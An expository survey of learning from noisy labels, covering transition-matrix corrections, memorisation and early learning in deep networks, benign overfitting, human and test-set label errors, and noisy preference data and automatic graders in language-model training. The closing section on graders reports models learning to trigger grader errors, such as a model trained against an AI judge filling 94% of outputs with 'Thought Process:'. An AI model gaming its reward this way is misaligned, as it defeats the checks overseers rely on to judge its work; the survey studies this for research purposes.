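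Mutual irreducibility is a weaker condition than requiring perfect examples. Two bell curves with the same width and different centres satisfy it, because far enough out on either side practically everything belongs to the class centred on that side. Bell curves with different widths do not satisfy it.

The account that satisfies the condition is always the one with the most label noise. If the labels at this customs post were all correct and nervousness were just an unreliable sign, the method would still estimate that a fifth of the labels were false. We can't tell from the data whether the condition holds.

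*Volume minimisation* also favours the noisiest T that fits. The noisy-label probabilities of any input are a weighted average of the rows of T, so they lie inside the shape whose corners are those rows. The method trains the network and T together and favours the smallest shape that still encloses the predictions, since a smaller shape corresponds to a noisier T. With three or more classes, points along the sides can determine the corners even if no input lies at a corner. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known version, VolMinNet, among methods that assume class-conditional noise.

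When a small set of trusted labels is available, Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest trying a grid of possible flip-rate matrices and keeping the rule that does best on the trusted examples. Kearns also tried a grid of noise rates, but could choose the rule that disagreed least with the noisy labels, because equal flip rates don't change how rules rank by expected error.

Patrini and colleagues estimated T for Clothing1M by counting how labels were flipped in the 50,000 images that have both a noisy label and a checked one. Training on the million noisy images gave 68.9% accuracy with cross-entropy, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on the 50,000 checked images alone gave 75.2%, so the checked labels were evidently more useful as training data than for estimating T. The noisy images still helped, since training the forward-corrected network further on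 the checked images gave 80.4%.

### What a wrong matrix costs

Suppose searches miss 30% of smugglers and wrongly label 10% of innocent travellers as smugglers, but the official assumes both error rates are 20%. The official then flags any group of similar travellers in which more than half are labelled smugglers. If a share p of a group smuggles, the share labelled as smugglers is 0.1 + 0.6p, which exceeds one half only when p is above two thirds. So the official clears people who are 60% likely to be smuggling, however much data there is.

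An error of the same size in the estimated flip rate matters more when the noise is heavy. Van Rooyen and Williamson bound the change in the corrected loss by the difference between the two inverse matrices. Mistaking a flip rate of 20% each way for 25% can change the corrected loss by at most a third of the largest ordinary loss, while mistaking 40% for 45% can change it by up to five times the largest ordinary loss. Kearns had found the same pattern for statistical queries, where the tolerable error in the flip rate η shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2η)². Counting disagreements avoids the problem because it doesn't use the flip rate.

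In experiments, errors in the rates have done less harm than these bounds allow. When Natarajan and colleagues misstated the rates by up to 0.4 on six small benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed close to what the true rates gave. For the deep networks of Patrini and colleagues, using the estimated T instead of the true one lowered accuracy by a median of 10 points.

### Corrected losses in 2025 and 2026

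*Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) still takes backward and forward correction as the baseline for the field. Most newer work tries to do without a single T. In the 2026 tests by Hu and Ma, the robust loss BEF gained 2 points over cross-entropy on Clothing1M without any matrix, whereas forward correction had gained 0.9 in the original experiments. (The training set-ups differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

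Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, object that estimates of the transition matrix vary a lot from sample to sample, and that a single matrix can't describe errors that depend on the image. They replace the matrix with a small neural network that predicts the true label from the noisy label and the main network's internal representation of the image. This small network acts as an inverse of T that can change from one image to the next.

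Training that small network requires images with both clean and noisy labels, but Lin and colleagues have only clean labels for their trusted images. They therefore give the main network a second output that learns to predict noisy labels, and use it to estimate the noisy labels the trusted images would probably have had. The main network then trains further on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats. To keep errors in one round from carrying over to the next, each new label is a weighted average of the original label and all the corrections so far, with weights chosen using held-out trusted images.

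On CIFAR the correction step takes about 1% of the training time, but the method uses 5,000 trusted images out of 50,000. A harder test on CIFAR-100 uses 1,000 trusted images, or ten per class.

Shi and colleagues use neither T nor trusted images. They add a term to the existing loss, based on the gap between the network's probability for the given label and its highest probability for any other class. The term widens this gap for examples where it is already large and has little effect on the rest, which are more likely to be mislabelled. It raised accuracy by up to 3.39% across five base methods and six benchmarks. The method relies on the network's confidence to tell true labels from false ones and, unlike a corrected loss with the right T, is not guaranteed to find the network that clean labels would have given.

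## Why can a network that memorises random labels still learn from noisy ones?

The classical reason for choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements is that a bad rule is unlikely to match many false labels by luck. That holds only if the hypothesis class is small for the amount of data, and neural networks are not small in this sense. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this directly. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing the settings. These are the results for a network with 1.6 million weights:

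| Training labels | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | 100% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

Even a fairly small network can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights are enough for n inputs with d numbers each, which is a little over 100,000 weights for CIFAR-10. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, so that each lands at a different point. The network then computes a function on that line that starts flat and can bend once just before each point. Setting the bends from left to right gives each point its required value, because later bends don't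 change earlier values.

The ability to memorise random labels undermines the advice to minimise disagreements. A network that has memorised the false labels disagrees with fewer training labels than the target function does. Counting disagreements also can't distinguish between the many networks that fit every label. One may be excellent, while another, also trained to give random answers on the test images, is no better than chance on them.

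The classical sample bounds don't help either. If a network can fit any labelling of 50,000 images, the formula of Blumer and colleagues requires about 28 million clean examples to reach an error of 10% on a yes-or-no task.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels count against the idea that training reaches only the simple rules in the class. No rule can predict random labels on new images. If training could reach only a small set of rules, the error would have to be high on the training set too, but it was almost zero.

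Yet the same networks learn when only some of the labels are random. Zhang and colleagues replaced each label with a random one with probability p. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily with p and reached 90% only when all the labels were random. Something about the training procedure or the images must lead the networks to rules that work better on new images than other rules that fit the same training set.

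### Regular patterns come first

A network can learn from noisy labels partly because it learns patterns that generalise before it memorises the false labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked while the network still disagreed with many of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the false ones.

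Real data has shared patterns that make some examples easy to learn. Arpit and colleagues trained a simple network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The time needed to fit a training set also grew faster with its size when part of the data was noise, presumably because a new real example mostly repeats patterns the network has already learned, while a random one has to be stored separately.

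Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had found that such measures don't prevent memorisation. The two results are compatible because, if memorisation is slower, training can stop before the network fits the wrong labels.

*Early stopping* means ending training near the peak in accuracy. Finding that peak requires held-out labels. These can be noisy if the flips are random, because random flips don't change the ranking of rules by how often they disagree with the labels. Uneven flips, however, may shift the peak.

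### Why correct labels win at the start

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, showed that this order doesn't require a deep network. Their model has two classes of inputs, scattered around opposite points v and −v in a high-dimensional space. A linear classifier learns to separate them by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

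In each step, every example pushes the weights along its own input, in the direction that favours its given label. The strength of the push is 1 − u, where u is the probability the classifier currently gives that label. At the start u is 1/2 for all examples, so they all push equally hard. If 20% of the labels are false, there are four correct pushes for every false one, and the weights move towards v. The first step is the same as it would be with the unhinged loss, so random flips don't change its direction on average.

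Suppose, to simplify, that the classifier gives every example's true class the same probability. For 100 examples, the pushes along v are then:

| Probability given to the true class | Push from one correct label | Push from one false label | 80 correct labels together | 20 false labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 28 | 13 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 |

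In the bottom row the two sides balance, and the classifier still gives every example the right answer. Training would end there if v were the only direction, but each input also has its own random part, which hardly overlaps with the others'. Along these private directions, a false label now pushes the weights four times as hard as a correct one. Moving the weights that way raises the score of the false label and changes little else, so the classifier gradually memorises it.

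Liu and colleagues proved that training goes through these two stages if the scatter in each direction is small and, at this noise rate, the number of dimensions is between 80% and 100% of the number of examples. They saw the same sequence in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later reproduced the false labels.

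The table suggests maintaining the push from correct labels. Liu and colleagues do this by storing a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement with it. Suppose this average gives the true class 90%, the network currently gives it 80%, and the new term has weight 1. The push from a correct label then rises from 0.2 to 0.69, and the push from a false one falls from 0.8 to 0.31. The total push from eighty correct labels is then about 55, compared with about 6 from twenty false ones. The method depends on the early predictions being right, because the term would reinforce an early error just as strongly.

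### Staying close to the starting point

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the inputs form K tight clusters, that each cluster belongs to one class, and that only a limited share of the labels in each cluster are false. After a number of steps typically at most of order K, the network gives the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The theorem tolerates up to a quarter of false labels in each cluster for two classes, but only about 3% for ten equally spaced classes.

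Their experiments went far beyond that limit. They gave random labels to half of the MNIST training digits. When training was stopped early, a network with 4.8 million weights still predicted the true labels of almost the whole training set. When training continued, the network fitted the false labels and got worse on new digits.

Li and colleagues also showed why memorising takes longer. For a network to give clearly different answers to two inputs a small distance r apart, its weights must move a distance proportional to 1/r from their starting values. While the weights are near those values, the network's outputs for all inputs in a cluster change together, so it gives them all the majority label. On this account, a large network whose training stops early behaves like a learner that makes one yes-or-no decision per cluster. Such a learner has few enough functions to choose from that the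 classical argument about majorities applies.

This suggests measuring a trained network by how far it has moved rather than by how many weights it has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes several bounds that replace the number of weights with another measure, such as their magnitude or the margin by which the network classifies its training examples correctly. In the PAC-Bayes approach, the penalty grows with the distance between the learned distribution over networks and one fixed in advance. Such bounds have given meaningful guarantees for networks on problems the size of MNIST, where bounds based only on the number of weights give none.

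### How much noise the majority can survive

If correct labels win by outnumbering each kind of false label, they should win even when most labels are false. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correct labels and diluted it with random ones:

| Data | Random labels per clean one | Share of labels that are correct | Share of each wrong class | Accuracy on clean test images |
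|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (among the top five guesses) |

These results are less surprising than they sound. The noise rate in the MNIST row is 89.1%, just below the 90% limit for random flips among ten classes.

The amount of data needed also fits the classical pattern. With α random labels per clean one, the lead of the true class over each wrong class is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels needed should grow roughly as (1 + α)². Since one label in 1 + α is clean, the number of clean labels needed should grow roughly in proportion to 1 + α. For 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, a fivefold increase compared with the 4.6-fold increase this rough calculation predicts.

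Larger batches helped, because the gradients from random labels within a batch roughly cancel. Accuracy also remained high when the false labels were concentrated in particular classes, until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the true one.

Dilution is a milder test than flipping because it adds false labels without removing true ones. Most images also appeared in the data many times with different labels, and no network can fit contradictory labels for the same image. To check whether this repetition mattered, Rolnick and colleagues put the noisy labels on new images in one MNIST experiment, and the results were essentially the same.

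### Trusting the examples with low loss

Early learning also gives a way to guess which labels are false. When a two-class network assigns the true class a probability of 80%, the cross-entropy loss is 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a false one. Once the network has memorised every label, both losses are near zero and can no longer be used to tell false labels from correct ones.

Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, each only on the examples for which the other has a small loss. DivideMix (2020) fits a mixture of two distributions to the losses, treats the examples in the high-loss group as unlabelled, and has the networks label them instead. Both methods assume that the false labels contradict what the networks learn first, and this assumption can fail in several ways.

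When noise is heavy, the losses of clean and corrupted examples overlap. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the two groups of losses were nearly separate when 30% of the data was corrupted but overlapped at 50%.

Selection also favours easy examples. Liu and colleagues note that these have small gradients, which slows learning, and may not be varied enough for the network to do well on new data. Rare examples are affected most. According to *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), many datasets contain a large share of examples with features that occur only once, and a network has to memorise these examples to predict them correctly. An image of an unusual dog and an image of a cat labelled "dog" both have a high loss early in training, so a method that discards the mislabelled image will tend to discard the unusual one too.

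False labels that follow a pattern are harder to handle than random ones, since a network learns patterns first. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, list DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 74.2% with 50% random flips but only 52.3% with 40% of labels flipped between pairs of classes. On a version of the same images with human labelling errors, co-teaching reached 40.5%, compared with 47.8% for plain cross-entropy.

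Fan and Li attribute part of the problem to the replacement labels. When a method gives less weight to the given label, it automatically gives more to the network's prediction, although the network learned from the same faulty labels. They found that among the human-labelled images such a method rates as most likely to be clean, the network's prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

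Their remedy scores the network's prediction and the given label separately. The prediction counts only if it is confident. The label is trusted more if the image keeps the same neighbours from the early layers to the late ones, because false labels distort the late layers more. Adding this to existing methods raised average accuracy by only about 0.5 to 1.2 points. A confidence test also can't catch errors the network makes confidently, which were 19.2% of the cases in the group rated cleanest. Lin and colleagues use trusted images to keep the network from reinforcing such errors.

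All of these tests use image classifiers, so they say little about how well low-loss selection works for language models.

### When fitting every false label does little harm

Stopping early isn't always necessary. A network can sometimes fit every false label and still predict almost as well as possible, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial classifier that shows this is at least conceivable. The classifier agrees with the target everywhere except at the exact inputs of the mislabelled training examples, so it fits all the labels and is essentially never wrong on new inputs.

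Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, identified when an ordinary learner comes close to this. The task is to predict a number from a weighted sum of features, with random errors in the training answers. If there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the answers exactly, and they studied the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

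Take 1,000 examples with p independent bell-shaped features of equal variance. The extra squared error from fitting the noise averages 1,000/(p − 1,001) times the noise variance:

| Features | Extra squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 11,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

Memorising errors in the training answers does severe harm with 1,100 features and almost none with 100,000. In the larger space, each example has its own direction, nearly at right angles to all the others, and the learner can store the error in that example's answer along it. A new input overlaps with each direction by only about 1/√p, where p is the number of features, or 1/316 for 100,000 features. The overlaps with a thousand examples have random signs, so the stored errors add up to about a tenth of the typical error in one answer, or 1% of the variance of those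 errors.

But when 100,000 features have equal variance, 1,000 examples are too few to learn most of the true pattern. Benign overfitting needs a few strong features that carry the pattern and a great many weak ones to absorb the noise. By Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, with n examples, k strong features and p equally weak ones, the harm from the noise is about k/n + n/p times the noise variance, up to constant factors. For 1,000 examples, 10 strong features and 100,000 weak ones, that is 2% of the noise variance. The total variance of the weak features must also be small compared with the number of examples, or they will absorb the pattern too.

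*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to learners that keep other measures of the weights small, and reports that the shape of the data can matter. If the learner minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, overfitting can be benign for bell-shaped data but not for other data, or the reverse.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved a similar result for a network with two layers. The inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ in p dimensions, and an adversary may corrupt a small constant share of the labels. Gradient descent fits all n training labels, and the probability of disagreeing with a new noisy label is at most

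η + 2e^(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and C is a constant. Since even the target disagrees with a share η of noisy labels, the network is nearly perfect when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p. In this setting the false labels never take over the training. The inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so the loss on every example falls at about the same rate.

The theorem requires p to be larger than roughly n². For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would mean at least 2.5 billion dimensions, but each image has only 3,072 numbers. So it is unsurprising that overfitting on real images tends to do moderate harm. In Hu and Ma's tests on CIFAR-100, for example, randomly flipping 40% of the labels reduced the accuracy of cross-entropy training by over two fifths, though it remained far better than guessing.

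A simple example of the middle ground is a rule that copies the label of the most similar training image. It fits every training label, and if neighbouring images belong to the same class, it is wrong about a new image with probability η, the same as the teacher's error rate.

### The cost in robustness

Even if a model has low error on new inputs, the noise it has memorised can leave it vulnerable to *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations to an input chosen to produce a wrong answer. In the regression example, if each of the 100,000 weak features has a variance of 0.0001, the noise stored in them shifts the prediction for an ordinary new input by about a tenth of the typical error in the training answers. Moving the input by only 3% of the length of its weak part, in the worst direction, shifts the prediction by ten times as much. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting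 for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that this vulnerability can become extreme even when the true model is robust.

Sanyal and colleagues proved the first general result of this type for classification, and Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed its strongest assumptions. Cover the space of inputs with N balls, each so small that an adversary can move any input in it to any other. With enough randomly flipped examples, most of the well-populated balls contain a training input with a false label. A classifier that fits all its labels is wrong at that input, so the adversary can move any other input in the ball there. If the sample has at least

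(8N/η) ln(2N/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ an adversary can cause errors on at least a quarter of all inputs. For 100 balls, a noise rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, this takes about 660,000 examples. The result holds for every classifier that fits the labels, whatever its design.

But covering images takes far more balls. For MNIST, with image changes of a typical size, Paleka and Sanyal estimated that the theorem would require more than 10^784 examples, although networks trained on 50,000 noisy digits are already vulnerable. They proved that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, because on some distributions a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. The vulnerability seen in practice must therefore come partly from the kinds of rule that networks tend to learn. Arpit and colleagues had seen a sign of this when the share of validation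 images with a nearby image that was classified differently rose sharply as their networks began to fit the noise.

Training on adversarially altered inputs reduces the problem but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Sanyal and colleagues found that such training leaves some false labels unfitted, along with some unusual but correct examples, which partly explains the lower accuracy. However, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proved that a linear classifier trained this way can fit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal on both ordinary and altered inputs, if the alterations are moderate.

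The pattern of the false labels also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random flips damage it almost as much as flips an adversary chooses, given slightly more data and slightly larger changes to the inputs. In their experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less damage than random flips at the same rate.

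## Does the theory hold when the teacher is a person or another model?

In most of the network experiments so far, researchers flipped some correct labels at random, so the errors had the form the theory assumes. People and programs make mistakes for reasons, so their mistakes can cluster, repeat or all err in the same direction.

### Labels from paid workers

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They counted the mistakes by comparing the new labels with the existing ones, which researchers treat as correct. Three workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and about 18% of their individual labels were wrong. Each CIFAR-100 image got only one new label, and 40% of these were wrong.

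Three labels per image are enough for a rough test of the classical assumption. Suppose each label were wrong independently with probability 17.7%, and all nine wrong classes were equally likely. This is what one would expect, next to what the published rates imply:

| CIFAR-10 images where | Independent random flips | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three labels is wrong | 44.2% | 40.2% |
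| The majority vote is wrong | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| All three workers give the same wrong label | 0.007% (about 3 images) | 0.48% (about 240 images) |

Human errors fall on fewer images than random flips would, and workers who mislabel the same image tend to make the same mistake. Second and third labels therefore help less than the theory of independent errors predicts. For some of the 240 images, the official label may be wrong rather than the workers' labels.

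A transition matrix can explain part of this, since it allows workers to confuse trucks with cars more often than with frogs. But under class-conditional noise, every truck image would be equally likely to be mislabelled as a car. Wei and colleagues used a trained network's internal representations to sort the images of each class into five groups of similar images, and compared the workers' mistakes across groups. The mistakes differed from those of simulated class-conditional noise by far more than chance would explain, with a p-value of about 10^−36, so the noise is instance-dependent.

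The weaker condition that the correct label is the most common one also fails for some classes. In CIFAR-100, workers gave images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the right one. Without outside information, a learner would assign those images to the wrong class.

Some of the "errors" also make it doubtful that every image has a single correct label. For example, several CIFAR-100 images show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers often chose "man".

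To measure what the difference costs, Wei and colleagues trained each method twice, on human labels and on artificial ones drawn from the same transition matrix. These are the test accuracies for the noisiest version of the CIFAR-10 labels, which uses a wrong label for every image that received one:

| Method | Human errors | Artificial errors, same matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7% | 86.7% |
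| Forward correction | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Peer loss | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% |

Forward correction and peer loss, which both assume class-conditional noise, lost five to seven points of accuracy when the errors were human rather than artificial. DivideMix, which guesses which labels are false and replaces them, lost almost nothing. The networks also memorised human errors more readily than artificial ones, presumably because a truck that a person mistakes for a car looks like one, and a network can learn that resemblance. On CIFAR-100, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of noise was within about 1.3 points for every method compared.

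Later methods have closed much of the gap on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. In Fan and Li's 2026 tests, the best result was 93.5% on the noisiest human CIFAR-10 labels and 66.6% on the human CIFAR-100 labels. The method that reached 66.6% also reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100 when 40% of the labels had artificial errors that depended on the image. So letting the flip rate vary between images isn't enough to imitate human labelling, though part of the shortfall must come from images with two defensible labels.

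Theorists still find it hard to give up the older assumption that errors depend only on the true class. Zou and Xia (2026), in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, select clean examples from data that combine images, text and sound, and they rely on this assumption in their proofs.

### Mistakes in the answer key

All these accuracies depend on the test labels being right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A network flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers examined each flagged example, or each one in a sample for the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten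 digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches.

The flagging step assumes class-conditional noise. Northcutt and colleagues cite Angluin and Laird for this assumption and justify it by noting that people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. That is a good reason to let error rates depend on the class, but it doesn't show that every tiger is equally likely to be mislabelled.

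The audit confirmed label errors in 5.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When experts also checked images that the network had not flagged, the estimate rose to nearly 20%, though in about half of those cases both the given label and another one fit. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to go through the whole set again. They found that about 12% of the labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

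If labelling errors in a test set were random flips, they would lower every model's score according to the same linear rule and leave the ranking unchanged. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the test labels, the ranking of 34 networks stayed nearly the same over the full test set but almost reversed on the mislabelled images. On those images, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had learned to predict the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images in the test set rose from 3% to 9%.

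*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides numbers for a more direct check. For 1,892 validation images, none of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels predicted the official label, and 61% of those official labels were wrong. These made up only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the validation set. For the other four fifths, at least one classifier predicted the same wrong label. If the wrong labels had been chosen at random from the other 999 classes, at least one classifier would have matched at most about 7% of them.

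Guo is mainly concerned with test sets that people build by keeping the images that current models get wrong. The stricter the filter, the more label errors it collects. In ImageNet-Hard, one such set, the answer key has no correct label for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet. The builders want correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present, but only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were of this kind.

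In other kinds of data, too, some classes are mistaken for particular others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) puts the share of bad labels in a standard collection of document images at 10.5% overall and 31% for documents labelled "letter". When a "letter" was relabelled, the new label was "memo" 84% of the time. A transition matrix would capture much of this pattern, but not the errors that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces in tests for language models. There, mistakes in an older test reappear in newer ones built from it, sometimes in many variants. A sample bound that counts these copies as independent examples gives too strong a guarantee.

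### Choosing between two answers

Developers also use people's preferences to train language models. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Each choice is a yes-or-no label, which makes the classical theory easy to apply, but nobody has the correct labels to compare the choices with.

The method took its modern form in Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people chose between video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and game players. If the scores of two clips differ by D, the model says that a person will prefer the higher-scoring clip with probability

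1/(1 + e^(−D))

This is already a sensible theory of rater error, in which raters choose almost at random when the clips are almost equally good and are nearly always right when the difference is large. It resembles Tsybakov noise, where flip rates may approach 1/2 but the more common answer is still the right one.

Christiano and colleagues thought that this was too optimistic about easy cases, since people keep making some mistakes however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. A random answer is right half the time, so this adds a flip rate of 5%, and the probability becomes

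0.9/(1 + e^(−D)) + 0.05

With D = 10, a choice that contradicts the model has a cross-entropy loss of 10 under the first formula and 3.0 under the second, so a careless click can no longer dominate training. This is forward correction, a method used for noisy image labels, with a flip rate the designers assumed rather than estimated.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the other correction, the unbiased one, to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. If preferences flip at a known rate ε, the corrected loss for a pair is the one that Natarajan and colleagues derived for equal flip rates. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in the classical theory. At 40% flips, that is 25 times as many pairs.

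Researchers tested a corrected version of direct preference optimization (DPO) by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, which a separate classifier scored. With 40% of the 10,000 preferences flipped, the average reward after 1,000 training steps was 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.99 for the corrected version, the same as with clean data. Conservative DPO, a popular alternative that treats each preference as slightly uncertain, scored 0.83. The gains were smaller on a public set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. There, the corrected version improved the win rate by about 2 points more than ordinary DPO for GPT-2 Large and 5 points more for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

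The film-review test meets the classical assumptions because its designers flipped preferences independently, at a known rate, and dropped every pair whose two reviews scored nearly the same. Real raters disagree most on those pairs.

Real raters may also share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can push their choices in one direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters with the same working conditions will share this bias. Suppose a tenth of raters choose the first of two equally good answers 80% of the time and the rest are neutral. The first answer then wins 53% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits the data exactly scores it 0.12 higher, a gap that more data from the same raters would measure more precisely but not remove.

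*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training ratings were replaced with random ones, and 75.7% when half were. A systematic shift in the ratings had little effect, but that shift was a general calibration error. Systematic errors confined to particular prompts are more worrying, because a model can learn them as if they were real preferences.

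### Automatic graders

Since 2025, much of the training of language models on mathematics and code has used programs as teachers. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. The grader may be a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs tests on the code, or it may be another language model.

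Let FP be the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer and FN the probability that it fails a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so correct answers are ahead by

J = 1 − FP − FN

J equals 1 − η₊ − η₋, the quantity that governs class-conditional noise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, proved for a simplified model of training that correct answers take over when J is above zero, wrong answers take over when it is below zero, and nothing changes systematically at zero. As long as J is positive, noise only slows learning, much as it only raises the required sample size in Angluin and Laird's theorem. In the *Rate or Fate?* experiments on Python tasks, models switched from learning to unlearning around J = 0, as predicted.

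The prediction that noise only slows learning is less secure, because real training stops at some point. With J = 0.3, the models in those experiments ended at 14.6 to 16.0 points, compared with 20.8 for clean grading, and did worse when most of the errors were wrong answers that passed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that flipping the marks for whole groups of answers to the same question lowered scores by at most 2 points, even with 15% of groups flipped. Flipping 10% of marks individually lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

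The errors above are all random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger an error, and that the error rate matters less. In the simple arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader but 0.6% with one that wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". A grader that wrongly passed answers beginning with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of harm.

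J can be high at the start of training even if the grader later fails. Suppose 1% of the wrong answers contain the trigger at that point, and the grader is otherwise perfect. Then J is 0.99. But if the model's ordinary answers are right 60% of the time, they get an average reward of 0.6, while an answer with the trigger always gets 1, so training makes the trigger more common. Once every answer contains it, the grader passes every wrong answer and J is 0.

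The classical theory assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution, whatever the noise. That assumption fails here because the learner moves its own examples to the places where the teacher errs, whereas even the adversary in the malicious noise model can corrupt examples only at a fixed rate. This also happens outside laboratory set-ups. When researchers trained a model against an AI judge that wrongly favoured the opening words of a reasoned answer, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

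Errors that the model cannot trigger can still be harmful if they match its own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier evidence of robustness came from answer keys that were assumed to be wrong but were partly right. When the keys were wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points at 10% noise and by 9.8 points at 100%. Forward correction didn't help even with the true noise rates, because its matrix describes how often each kind of answer is marked wrongly but not on which questions. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

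Correction helps when the errors are closer to class-conditional. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the unbiased approach to the update rule that most of this training uses. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1 to 7 points across such methods with real graders. The corrections need estimates of the error rates, and nobody has tested them against an error that the model can exploit.

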